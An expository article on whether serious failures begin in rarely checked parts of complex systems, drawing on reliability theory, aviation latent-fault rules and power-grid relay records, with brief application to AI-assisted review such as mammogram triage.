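# Serious failures in rarely checked parts of complex systems, and what they imply for AI-assisted review

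## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Complex systems such as aircraft, power stations, hospitals and large computer programs rely on checks to keep failures rare. Mechanics inspect engines, for example, and programmers read each other's changes before release. No organisation can check everything equally often, and engineers and safety investigators often report that serious failures begin in places the checks skip, such as standby equipment, code that runs only after an error, start-up and shutdown, components exempt from inspection, and rare inputs. If they are right, an organisation that wants fewer disasters should spend less of its effort re-inspecting what it already inspects well. The same question arises when an AI system examines, ranks or passes items such as mammograms and code changes, because any such arrangement checks some items less closely than others.

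An invented example will help define the terms. An office building has two drainage pumps in the basement. The main pump runs every day, and the caretaker listens to it on his morning round. The standby pump should start if the main one stops. In March a bearing in the standby pump rusts solid, and nobody notices because nobody runs that pump. In November the main pump's motor burns out, the standby pump fails to start, and the basement floods.

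The rusted bearing is a latent fault, a defect that has no visible effect until some other event exposes it. The trigger is the event that turns the latent fault into a failure, here the motor burning out. The caretaker's round is a routine check, meaning any test, inspection, audit or review that people carry out as standard practice. Coverage is the fraction of possible faults that a check can reveal, or the fraction of items it reaches. The round reaches one of the two pumps, and even there, listening may reveal a worn bearing but not a fraying cable. The standby pump is a rarely checked case, meaning any component, operating state, code path or input that routine checks seldom or never reach.

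Exposure is how much a part of the system is used, in hours, operations or items, and it is the denominator of any failure rate. Low exposure and low coverage often go together, as they do for the standby pump, but they are separate properties. A pipe behind a wall may carry water all day without anyone looking at it. The unit of exposure also matters. An aircraft engine on short routes can look worse per hour than per flight, because take-off and climb stress it much more than cruise does. For this reason, Nowlan and Heap (1978) track aircraft equipment in both flying hours and flights in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a manual United Airlines prepared for the US Department of Defense.

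AI-assisted review is review in which an AI system flags, ranks, comments on or passes items, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The other terms also apply to it. For example, if a hospital lets software clear the mammograms it scores as least suspicious, and radiologists read only the rest, the cleared scans count as rarely checked by humans, even though they may be most of the scans.

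### Three readings of the claim

The statement that serious failures begin where nobody checks has at least three meanings, and people who defend it tend to move between them.

On the share reading, more than half of all serious failures arise in rarely checked cases. On the rate reading, rarely checked cases fail more often per unit of exposure than the rest of the system. On the leftover reading, the faults that remain after checking are the ones the checks could not find.

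The leftover reading is close to true by definition. If a check reveals every fault within its coverage, and someone repairs those faults, any that remain lie outside its coverage. The only exceptions are faults that the check could have caught but missed, and faults that appear after the check is over. A check's miss rate is the fraction of faulty items that it passes as sound. A programmer who says that the bugs her team ships are the ones its tests cannot catch is probably right, but this would be about as true with excellent tests as with poor ones. Nobody could tell from her remark how many bugs remain, or whether any of them will ever do serious harm.

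The share and rate readings are both empirical claims, and either can be true without the other. Suppose that rarely checked cases make up 20% of a system's use and 30% of its serious failures. Dividing share of failures by share of use gives 30/20, or 1.5, for these cases and 70/80, or 0.875, for the rest, so the rarely checked cases fail at about 1.7 times the rate of the others. Yet 70% of the failures arise in the checked part. Conversely, suppose that a factory inspects one delivery in five, choosing those from the suppliers it trusts least, and that 70% of its serious failures trace back to the uninspected 80%. Most failures then come from uninspected deliveries, even though these fail less often than the inspected ones.

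| Use that is rarely checked | Failures that arise there | Failure rate relative to the rest | Share reading | Rate reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 1.7 | false | true |
| 80% | 70% | 0.6 | true | false |
| 20% | 60% | 6 | true | true |

If rarely checked cases make up a fraction *e* of use and fail *r* times as often as the rest, their share of failures is *re* / (*re* + 1 − *e*). This share exceeds one half only if *r* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. Rarely checked cases must therefore fail more than 4 times as often as the rest if they make up 20% of use, more than 19 times as often at 5%, and more than 99 times as often at 1%. The share reading becomes harder to satisfy as the cases become rarer, and evidence that a rare state is several times as dangerous as normal running is not enough to establish it.

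The two readings also lead to different decisions. In the system where rarely checked cases account for 20% of use and 30% of failures, a safety manager with one more inspector would do well to assign them to those cases first, other things being equal, because they have more failures per unit of use. But eliminating every failure there would still leave 70% of the original number. The failure rate in the checked part also depends partly on the checks, so it may rise if she cuts existing inspections to make room for new ones.

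The words "serious" and "begin" in the claim also need careful definition. Failures that kill people or stop a city's power may be distributed quite differently from failures in general, most of which are trivial. It can also be unclear where a failure began. Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, holds that catastrophe requires multiple failures, and the flooded basement needed two. One investigator might decide that the flood began with the bearing and count it as a rarely checked case, while another might decide that it began with the motor, which the caretaker heard every morning, and count it as a frequently checked one.

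### Where the idea comes from

Aircraft maintenance supplied much of the vocabulary. Nowlan and Heap call an equipment function evident if the crew will notice its loss during normal duties, and hidden if they will not. An engine's fire detector works all the time but gives no sign if it stops working. The extinguisher that backs it up does nothing until there is a fire, so the crew learn whether it works only when they need it. In this vocabulary, a hidden failure is a latent fault in protective or standby equipment that shows only when someone needs the equipment.

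A hidden failure removes protection without doing direct harm. Nowlan and Heap illustrate the loss with two items that each have a 1% chance of failing on a given flight, which they call a very high failure rate. If both items work at take-off, the chance that both fail on that flight is 0.01 × 0.01, or one flight in 10,000. If one has already failed unnoticed, the chance that the other will also fail is 0.01, or one flight in 100. The calculation doesn't show how often real aircraft take off with one item already failed.

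Their definitions fit the popular claim badly. They call a failure critical if it could have a direct effect on safety, and since a failure without evident results cannot have such an effect, every critical failure is evident by definition. They also prescribed scheduled "failure-finding" inspections for every hidden-function item that has no other maintenance task, and an extinguisher that mechanics test on schedule is no longer rarely checked. The one count they give that looks relevant sorts failures of every severity by who reported them, so it can't provide the share or the rate in question. It covers a fleet of Boeing 747s over ten months of 1975, when operating crews made 66.1% of the failure reports that came in while the aircraft were away from the maintenance base.

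The sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) argued in *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, that in some systems several small failures will eventually interact in a way that no designer foresaw. These systems combine interactive complexity, meaning many branching and unplanned links between parts, with tight coupling, meaning that processes run fast and leave no slack in which to stop a disturbance from spreading. Perrow comes closest to the claim when he remarks that some interactions are intended but rarely activated, so operators and designers forget about them. His example is a water connection inside a reactor's containment building, which maintenance crews use occasionally and which plays no part in producing power.

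Perrow did not think that such interactions account for most accidents. He used "normal" in his title to mean inherent in the system, not frequent. He wrote that simple, planned interactions predominate in every system, even the most complex. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, he calls accidents from component failure "vastly more frequent" than accidents from unforeseen interactions, and denies that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez were caused by such interactions. Even at Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident from which he developed the theory, three of the four failures had happened before. If unforeseen interactions are the rarely checked cases, his view contradicts the share reading. But the two categories match only loosely, because a component that fails on its own may also be one that nobody inspected.

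In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) distinguished active failures from latent failures. Active failures are errors with immediate effects, made by front-line staff such as pilots, drivers and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions whose damage may lie dormant for years, and most are made by designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff. Reason argued that front-line staff often only trigger accidents that latent failures have already made possible. His term is broader than "latent fault" because it includes understaffing and poor training as well as equipment defects.

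Reason cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. Operators had initiated only about 8% of these causes, while design deficiencies made up 33% and deficient procedures or documentation about a fifth. This is evidence that causes lie away from the control room, but not that they lie away from checks, because the analysis sorted causes by origin. A procedure that staff audited every month would fall into the same category as one that nobody had opened for ten years. The percentages are also shares of causes rather than of events, since the reports averaged more than two root causes each, and they come with no figure for exposure. Reason wrote that his comparison of latent failures to germs resident in the body was "far from being a workable theory", and that it would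 fail if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect.

Reason's later works widened the idea. Reason (1997), in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, argued that most effective remedies for human error concern working conditions, and so are the responsibility of technical managers and regulators. According to *James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model*, a textbook chapter, the book describes latent conditions as present in all organisations. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. In this model, an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up. He also wrote that nearly all adverse events combine active failures with latent conditions. These statements make the claim less useful as a guide to where failures concentrate. If every organisation has latent conditions, finding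 one after an accident does little to explain why that organisation had the accident and its neighbour did not. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004) reports that Reason made much the same point at two conferences in 2003, saying that the presence of remote factors does not distinguish accidents from normal states and that a more exhaustive inquiry will find more of them.

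The claim draws on respected work by Nowlan and Heap, Perrow, and Reason, but none of them measured it. They did not count serious failures by whether routine checks had reached the place where each failure began, or compare such counts with exposure.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from given assumptions. An engineer who knows a test's coverage, the interval between tests and the rate at which faults arise can calculate the remaining risk from faults the test cannot reveal. This kind of calculation suits the leftover reading well, and theory can also identify the conditions under which the share reading would follow. But the inputs have to come from elsewhere. For example, the one-in-10,000 figure for the two aircraft items holds only if they fail independently. A shared power supply, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both, would make the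 figure wrong.

Only failure records can yield both share and rate for systems in actual use. To do so, they must show where each failure arose, whether routine checks reached that place, and how much use each class of cases received. Even the first entry depends on what each operator counts as a failure. Nowlan and Heap describe how one airline might record the removal of an engine for loose turbine blades as a failure, while another might call the same removal precautionary and leave it out of its failure data. Nobody knows when a hidden failure happened, so by convention maintenance staff log the equipment's age when someone discovers the fault. A fault that went unnoticed for two years can therefore look the same in the records as one that went unnoticed for two days.

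Investigations are best at explaining how a failure happened. They can establish how long a fault lay dormant, why each check missed it and what finally exposed it, and a single sound case proves that a failure can happen that way. It is harder to estimate what share of failures happen that way, because organisations investigate the failures that seem important or puzzling. It is harder still to estimate the rate at which given conditions lead to failure. As Perrow points out, when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and no one examines the plants that had both conditions and no accident. As a rare attempt to find the missing denominator, he cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal, none of which met the other conditions for a catastrophe.

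The investigator's theory also affects what the investigation finds. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* makes this point about accident models in general. For example, after a runway overrun at Bangkok in 1999, Australian investigators used Reason's model and identified deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for landing on waterlogged runways. The captain had ordered the landing abandoned, then suddenly reversed the order without telling his first officer, and Young and colleagues argue that this reversal was the decisive event. The same accident can therefore count for or against the claim, depending on who classifies it, and a tally of conclusions from many inquiries may reflect investigators' habits.

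Experiments avoid the problem of the unknown total because the experimenter plants the faults and knows how many there are. She can also vary how common the faults are while holding everything else fixed. If inspectors miss a larger fraction of the same faults when those faults are rare, then rarity is a cause of missed faults. An experimenter can also randomly assign reviewers to work with or without an AI system and compare their miss rates. These results bear on the rate reading, but only through one of several mechanisms. They cannot show what share of a hospital's missed cancers are among its rare or lightly read cases, because the experimenter sets the mix of cases in the laboratory.

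## Reliability theory: why faults that tests cannot find come to dominate the remaining risk

A standby pump can be broken for months before anyone finds out. Reliability engineers calculate the fraction of time a device spends in this undetected failed state. That fraction depends on how often people test the device and, if it stays in service long enough, even more on the faults the test cannot find.

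### A standby device and its test

Suppose that idle pumps break down at a constant rate of λ per year, and that the caretaker starts the pump every *T* years and repairs it if it doesn't run. A breakdown is equally likely at any point between two tests, so the pump has been broken for *T*/2 years on average when he discovers it. With λ breakdowns a year, the pump is therefore unavailable λ*T*/2 of the time. If λ is 0.01, or one breakdown per hundred pump-years, and the caretaker tests once a year, λ*T*/2 is 0.005, so there is a 0.5% chance that the standby pump is already broken when the main pump fails. The same arithmetic applies to other standby equipment, such as the relays that disconnect a faulty power line.

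In their lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology), Lundteigen and Rausand derive this result by averaging. The probability that the pump has broken down within *t* years of a test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The average of λ*t* between 0 and *T* is λ*T*/2.

The formula assumes a perfect test. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a companion set of slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, lists the conditions for one. The test must take place under the same conditions as a real emergency, it must reveal every hidden failure without causing new ones, and the repair must leave the device as good as new. Rausand and Lundteigen call these assumptions unrealistic, though realistic enough in some cases. For example, a caretaker who runs the pump for one minute in a dry basement won't learn that it overheats after an hour of pumping.

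Coverage enters the calculation by splitting the breakdowns into two groups. If the test can reveal a fraction *C* of them, these occur at a rate of *C*λ and last *T*/2 years on average. The others occur at a rate of (1 − *C*)λ, and no test ends them. As Rausand and Lundteigen point out, they may stay hidden for the whole life of the system unless an overhaul renews it or a real demand exposes them. If the owner replaces the pump after *L* years, a breakdown that the test cannot reveal lasts *L*/2 years on average, and the average unavailability is

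½*C*λ*T* + ½(1 − *C*)λ*L*.

If λ is 0.01 a year, coverage is 0.9, the test is yearly and the pump's life is 20 years, the first term (testable breakdowns) is 0.0045 and the second (untestable breakdowns) is 0.0100. The 10% of breakdowns that the test cannot find therefore account for 69% of the unavailability. The chance that a pump contains an untestable breakdown starts at zero and grows by about 0.001 a year, so it passes the steady 0.0045 from testable breakdowns midway through the fifth year.

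| Change | From testable breakdowns | From untestable breakdowns | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0045 | 0.0100 | 0.0145 | – |
| Test twice as often | 0.00225 | 0.0100 | 0.01225 | 16% |
| Test continuously | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 31% |
| Raise coverage to 0.95 | 0.00475 | 0.0050 | 0.00975 | 33% |
| Replace the pump after 10 years | 0.0045 | 0.0050 | 0.0095 | 34% |

A caretaker would reduce the risk more by improving his yearly test to catch half of the breakdowns it now misses than by running the current test on the pump every minute.

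Untestable breakdowns cause more than half of the unavailability only if *L*/*T* is greater than *C*/(1 − *C*), which is 9 for a coverage of 90% and 99 for a coverage of 99%. With yearly tests over 20 years, this happens when coverage is below about 95%. *Safety: Understanding SIL, Cpt and PFDavg* (Merten, 2025), a trade article by a safety consultant, gives typical coverages of 95 to 99% for the logic unit of an industrial safety system and 50 to 95% for its valves, but doesn't say where the ranges come from. With the pump's test schedule and lifetime, untestable breakdowns would cause 17% of the unavailability at a coverage of 99%, and 95% of it at a coverage of 50%.

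Valves have low coverage because testing them fully is often impractical. A shutdown valve in a chemical plant stands open for years and has to close in an emergency. Closing it fully as a test often means shutting down the plant, which costs money and, as Rausand and Lundteigen note, adds some risk during the shutdown and restart. Many operators therefore move the valve through perhaps 15% of its travel, which is enough to show that it isn't stuck but not whether it would close tightly.

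### Where faults accumulate

Unlike the pump, a computer program keeps gaining new faults as programmers change it. If they introduce *a* faults a year into one part of the program, and each fault has a chance *r* per year of being found and removed, the number of faults in that part levels off at *a*/*r*, where faults are removed as fast as they are introduced.

An online shop's programmers might introduce ten faults a year into the checkout page and ten into the routine that restores data after a crash. If each fault on the checkout page has a removal rate of 5 a year, it lasts about ten weeks on average. In the recovery routine the removal rate might be 0.1 a year, so a fault lasts ten years on average. The checkout page will eventually contain 2 faults on average and the recovery routine 100, although the programmers are equally careless in both places. Starting from zero, the recovery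 routine would take ten years to reach about 63 faults and twenty to reach about 86. After two years without trouble, a company could therefore judge its recovery code to be sound and fail to expect that faults will keep accumulating.

In the long run, the number of failures from each part depends on how many faults cause trouble before someone removes them. If the checkout code and the recovery routine each gain ten faults a year, and programmers fix each fault only after it has caused one failure, both parts produce ten failures a year. If reviewers catch nine out of ten checkout faults before they cause trouble but never look at the recovery routine, checkout produces one failure a year and the recovery routine still produces ten. Nearly all failures then come from the rarely checked part, because checks removed most of the faults elsewhere.

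### Software faults that survive testing

Programmers find many faults through failures, so they tend to fix the faults that cause frequent failures first. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) uses this fact to place an upper limit on a program's failure rate after a given amount of use.

If a fault causes failures at a rate of *f* per hour of use, and programmers fix it as soon as it causes one, the probability that it survives *t* hours is e^(−*ft*), where e ≈ 2.718. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after *t* hours is *f* multiplied by that probability, or *f*e^(−*ft*). This is small if *f* is large, because the fault has almost certainly been fixed, or if *f* is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure. Differentiating with respect to *f* shows that the contribution is greatest at *f* = 1/*t*, where it equals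 1/(e*t*). A program that started with *N* faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(e*t*) after *t* hours.

The contributions after 1,000 hours of use look like this:

| Average time for the fault to cause a failure | Chance that it survives 1,000 hours | Expected failures per million hours afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 368 |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 90 |
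| 100,000 hours | 99% | 10 |

The faults that individually add the most to the remaining risk are those that take, on average, about as long to appear as the program has been running. Almost all of the much rarer faults remain, but they matter only if there are very many of them. For a program with 100 initial faults and 10,000 hours of use, the expected failure rate is at most one per 272 hours.

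Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that the pattern of use stays stable, that fixing one fault does not affect the others, and that programmers fix each fault after its first failure. If programmers need *d* failures to diagnose a fault, the limit becomes *d* times as high. A new kind of use causes a temporary peak in failures. Bishop and Bloomfield also tested the theory on three experimental programs with 31 distinct faults, and most of the observed times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. The limit can be pessimistic, by a factor of about four if the faults' failure rates span five orders of magnitude. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic limit from evidence about how those rates are distributed.

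Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, independently reached a similar result for large programs. They argued that the failure rate after *t* tests is close to *k*/*t*, for some constant *k*, over a wide range of *t*, and reported that this pattern fits the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. They concluded from this that a component's contribution to the total failure rate does not depend on how often it runs.

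Suppose two components start with equal quality, but one runs in every test and the other runs in one test out of *n*. After *t* tests, the second has run only *t*/*n* times, so its failure rate per run is *k*/(*t*/*n*), which is *n* times that of the first. But it runs only 1/*n* as often, so each component contributes *k*/*t* to the system's failure rate.

If this is right, the rate reading of the popular claim is true for such programs: rarely run code fails far more often per run than heavily used code. If one of two equal components receives 1% of the use and the other receives 99%, the first fails about 99 times as often per run, and each produces half of their combined failures. The share of failures that arise in rarely run code is therefore roughly its share of the code, regardless of how much it is used. The share reading, that most failures arise in rarely run code, then holds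 for any program in which most of the code rarely runs.

This is the best theoretical support for the share reading, but it depends on three conditions. The rarely run code must have started out no better than the rest, and testing must exercise each component in proportion to its use. A team that tests its recovery routine far more often than customers need it will reduce that routine's contribution. Each component must also have run many times already. A routine that has run only five times still has most of its faults, but its failure rate per run can't be higher than it was at the start, so if it runs once in ten years, its contribution per year will be small.

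Brady and colleagues also showed that testing removes only the minimum number of faults needed for the program to pass its tests, which they called a version of Murphy's law. The remaining faults do no harm as long as the program is used much as it was tested. The researchers, one of whom ran a software company, had seen a second tester quickly find several important bugs in a program after the first tester had stopped finding bugs.

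### What a clean record can show

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The bound follows from the chance of *n* trials without a failure, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if each trial fails with probability *p*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

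Suppose an AI system clears 3,000 mammograms as free of cancer, and follow-up finds no cancer in any of the women. The hospital can then say with 95% confidence that the system wrongly clears at most 0.1% of scans like these. But suppose only 30 of the 3,000 scans came from women with breast implants, who form a stratum, a subgroup whose error rate the hospital would want to measure separately. For them, the hospital can say with the same confidence only that the error rate is at most about 10%. The two bounds are compatible because a 10% error rate in 1% of the scans adds just 0.1% to the overall rate.

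To lower the bound for women with implants to 0.1%, the hospital would need 3,000 clean scans from such women. It would have to follow up about 300,000 scans if it took them in the order they arrived, but far fewer if it deliberately sampled women with implants. The rule also assumes that follow-up reveals every error. If it reveals only half of them, both bounds double.

The same arithmetic limits what anyone can demonstrate about very reliable systems. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993) drew this conclusion in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) addressed the same problem in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based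 systems*. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) still cites both papers.

### One latent fault plus one more failure

Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure in an airliner at about one in a billion per flight hour. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Manufacturers cannot demonstrate such a low probability by flying, so they calculate it from the failure rates of components. These calculations can hide the danger of latent faults, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for certifying new airliner designs, sets limits on such faults.

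The FAA's main example is the loss of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991. According to the FAA's 2022 proposal for the rule, the aircraft took off with undetected contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. A short circuit then combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight, and 223 people died. Neither fault would have been enough alone, but nobody on board could have known that the contaminated valve left every flight one failure away from catastrophe.

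The FAA distinguishes the average risk across all flights of an aircraft model from the specific risk on a flight that already has a latent fault. Suppose one flight in ten has a latent fault, and the second failure has a probability of one in 100 million per flight hour. The average risk is then one in a billion per flight hour, which meets the standard for average risk, even though a tenth of all flights depend on a single remaining barrier. If instead one flight in a million has the latent fault and the second failure has a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour, the average is the same, but the risk on an affected flight is a million times higher than the average.

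The rule excludes both designs. It applies where two failures would be catastrophic together and either could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. The latent faults that could combine with a given second failure must have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, which limits how often aircraft fly one failure away from disaster. Once a latent fault is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, which limits the risk on those flights. The average standard still applies, and a design exactly at both limits would exceed its limit by a factor of ten.

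After the Lauda Air accident, the FAA ordered a third lock on the thrust reverser, so that the reverser would deploy in flight only after three failures. Where a third barrier is impractical, inspections must be frequent enough to keep the chance that an aircraft has the latent fault within the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the fault arises once in a million flight hours, inspecting every 1,000 hours is just enough, provided that the inspection can reveal every form of the fault. If a tenth of the faults take forms that it cannot reveal, the chance that an aircraft has one of them reaches 6 in 1,000 after 60,000 hours, however often mechanics inspect.

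The FAA at first wanted to apply the limit of 1 in 1,000 to every latent fault that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would burden systems that fail only when four or five things go wrong together. The final rule requires manufacturers to eliminate such faults where practical and otherwise to keep them as short-lived as they can. Neither requirement applies if the system would still meet the FAA's probability standards with the latent fault present.

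The FAA's reasoning supports separate limits on latent faults, but it doesn't show what share of accidents they cause. Besides accidents, its proposal cited three kinds of defect that airlines had reported in service, including a faulty fire-extinguisher switch that could have made an engine fire uncontrollable. The proposal did not compare these cases with the number of dangerous failures that involved no latent fault.

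### Constant rates, independence and equal severity

These formulas assume that faults arise at a constant rate, which is rarely true of real equipment. For the pump, untestable breakdowns still account for most of the unavailability under some very different assumptions. The figures below use the same 0.0045 contribution from testable breakdowns and the same 2% chance of an untestable breakdown by year 20. If untestable breakdowns come from wear, and their rate grows in proportion to the pump's age, their share of the unavailability drops from 69% to about 60%. If they are all present from the first day, perhaps because a fitter connected a pipe wrongly, their share rises to about 82%.

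Misjudging the coverage causes a larger error. An engineer who assumed the pump's test was perfect would calculate an unavailability of 0.005, about a third of the true figure. She couldn't discover the mistake from test records, because they contain only the breakdowns that tests reveal. Rausand and Lundteigen suggest estimating coverage from historical data on how each kind of equipment fails and expert judgement of which failures the test would catch. Even the testable breakdowns supply little data. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a single component with two hidden failures per million hours would pass a yearly test about 56 times before it first failed one.

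The assumption that components fail independently is the one that most often makes a system look safer than it is. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a system with three identical components, two of which must work. Each component has a hidden failure rate of one per million hours and is tested yearly. If 10% of the failures have a shared cause that disables all three components at once, these shared failures account for about 87% of the system's unavailability. The total unavailability is then more than six times what it would be if every failure were independent.

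Different checks can also miss the same faults. A second yearly test of the pump, also with 90% coverage, would raise the combined coverage to 99% and cut the unavailability by 59% if the two tests missed breakdowns independently of each other. If the second test had the same blind spots as the first, it would not reduce the unavailability.

Finally, an unavailability or a count of faults does not measure harm. A backup pump that is broken 1.45% of the time leads to about one flood in 700 years if the main pump fails once a decade. In the online shop example above, the recovery routine holds 98% of the faults. Suppose each of them causes a failure only once in 100 years, while each checkout fault causes one a year until someone fixes it. The recovery routine then produces about one failure a year and the checkout page two. But if a failed recovery destroys a year of orders and a failed checkout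 loses one sale, the recovery routine still does more harm. The owner would need to know how much harm each kind of failure does, which these formulas do not give.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All of these calculations weight each fault by how often ordinary use triggers it. That is reasonable for pumps, and for software whose users have no interest in making it fail. An attacker, however, looks for the input that triggers a fault and then supplies it. A fault that ordinary customers would trigger once in 100 years can cause a failure on the day the attacker finds it, and again every day until someone repairs it. If an attacker can reach the online shop's recovery routine and gain something by making it fail, the 100 faults there matter more to the shop's owner than the two on the checkout page.

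Clean records lose much of their value for the same reason. Suppose a review system makes errors on 10% of items of one rare kind and on no others. If that kind makes up 1% of ordinary items, the system's overall error rate is 0.1%. But someone who wants to get bad items through will submit only the rare kind, and the error rate on that person's items will be 10%.

The FAA's rule leaves out this problem, because it excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events that safety assessments must consider. Software researchers have studied a milder version, in which the pattern of use changes without anyone intending harm. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) extended the earlier limit on failure rates by accounting for how often each segment of a program runs under the old and new patterns of use. In some cases, Bishop could derive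 a maximum failure rate for any change in that pattern. A limit based on how often segments run may still understate the failure rate under attack, because an attacker can choose the one input within a segment that makes it fail.

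## Failure records from power grids, process plants and nuclear stations

Reliability theory shows how faults that tests cannot find could come to cause most failures. Whether they do in practice depends on quantities found only in failure records. Grid operators, chemical companies and nuclear regulators have kept such records for decades, and engineers often quote figures from them to support the claim that serious failures begin where nobody checks. Most of these figures concern either protective equipment or non-routine operation, such as start-up, shutdown, maintenance and recovery.

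### How a defective relay disconnects a healthy line

A protective relay monitors the current and voltage on a power line. If a fallen tree causes a short circuit, the relay opens circuit breakers to disconnect the line before the current damages it. It should not respond to short circuits on other lines, which have their own relays. Disconnecting a healthy line forces neighbouring lines to carry more power when the grid has already lost capacity.

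*The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) describes several ways in which a relay can make this mistake. One involves a pair of relays that protect the same line from opposite ends. Suppose the line runs from substation A to substation B, and a tree falls on the next line, just beyond B, causing a short circuit. The relay at A detects a surge of current towards B but cannot distinguish a short circuit just before B from one just after it. The relay at B detects that the short circuit is outside the line they protect, so it sends a blocking signal to A. The relay at A then does nothing, and the grid loses only the damaged line.

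Now suppose the communication link between the two relays broke two years ago. The link carries a signal only when one of the relays detects a short circuit outside their line, so a broken link looks the same as a working one on an ordinary day. When the tree falls, the blocking signal never reaches A, and the relay there disconnects a healthy line, so the grid loses two lines instead of one.

Even a short circuit on the guarded line would not have revealed the broken link, because neither relay sends a blocking signal in that case and both correctly disconnect the line. Only a short circuit in a particular area near the line exposes the fault. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, which introduced the idea of hidden failures in relays, calls this area the region of vulnerability. Relay engineers therefore use "hidden failure" mainly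 for equipment that acts when it should not, whereas a rusted standby pump fails to act when it should. Barnes and colleagues attribute most of these unwanted disconnections to relays being deliberately designed to risk disconnecting a healthy line rather than leave a faulty one connected.

A different design can reveal this latent fault without inspection. In some schemes, the relays exchange a blocking tone continuously and change it only when they detect a short circuit on their own line. A broken link can be detected at once because the tone stops. Other faults can still go unnoticed, such as a receiver stuck on the signal that permits disconnection.

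Modern digital relays test themselves, but Barnes and colleagues point out that these tests cannot detect errors in a relay's input and output circuits, or settings that an engineer chose wrongly. Technicians have to find those faults through maintenance, and Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that maintenance then becomes the main source of hidden failures, because technicians may forget to restore the original settings. It is therefore wrong to assume that a test creates no new faults. If one test in 100 leaves a wrong setting in place until the next test, the relay has a wrong setting 1% of the time, however often technicians test it.

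A blackout usually requires more than one such mistake. Thorp and Wang (2001) illustrate this in *Computer Simulation of Cascading Disturbances in Electric Power Systems* with a network of five substations. A relay correctly disconnects line 3, which changes the flow of power and exposes the relays on lines 2 and 4 and the relay protecting a generator. The generator's relay wrongly disconnects the generator, which exposes the relay on line 1. That relay then wrongly disconnects line 1, which can bring down line 4 and then the whole network.

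Thorp and Wang calculate the probability of such a sequence by multiplying the probabilities that each relay in it would act wrongly and that each of the other exposed relays would not. They also report that NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, has identified major disturbances involving six or seven such unlikely events. Six independent events with a 1% probability each would occur together once in a trillion times. The events must therefore have been more likely than 1%, at least after the earlier ones had strained the grid, so the simulation changes the probabilities with the flow of power at each step.

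Thorp and Wang simulated 41,053 blackouts on a model of the New York grid and identified the ten relays whose replacement would most improve its reliability. They assumed the failure probabilities, including that a new relay would be half as likely to fail. The ranking therefore shows where a hidden failure would do the most harm, which helps in deciding what to inspect, but not where hidden failures are.

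### Relays in large disturbances

*Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, a 1996 article by researchers at Virginia Tech and Cornell, cites a study of significant disturbances that NERC reported from 1984 to 1988. The study found relays "involved in one way or another" in 75% of the major disturbances, which is the figure engineers quote most often.

The 75% figure is weak evidence that hidden failures caused those disturbances. Relays are designed to respond to disturbances, so they operate in almost every large one. The figure could include relays that started a disturbance, those that made it worse and those that worked correctly.

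Counts of misoperations, in which protective equipment acts wrongly or fails to act, are more informative. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* reports that NERC recorded 60 transmission-related events in 2024, of which 34 (57%) involved misoperations. In 2023, 46 of 70 events (66%) did. These percentages are lower than 75%, but they are stronger evidence because they exclude events in which every relay worked properly.

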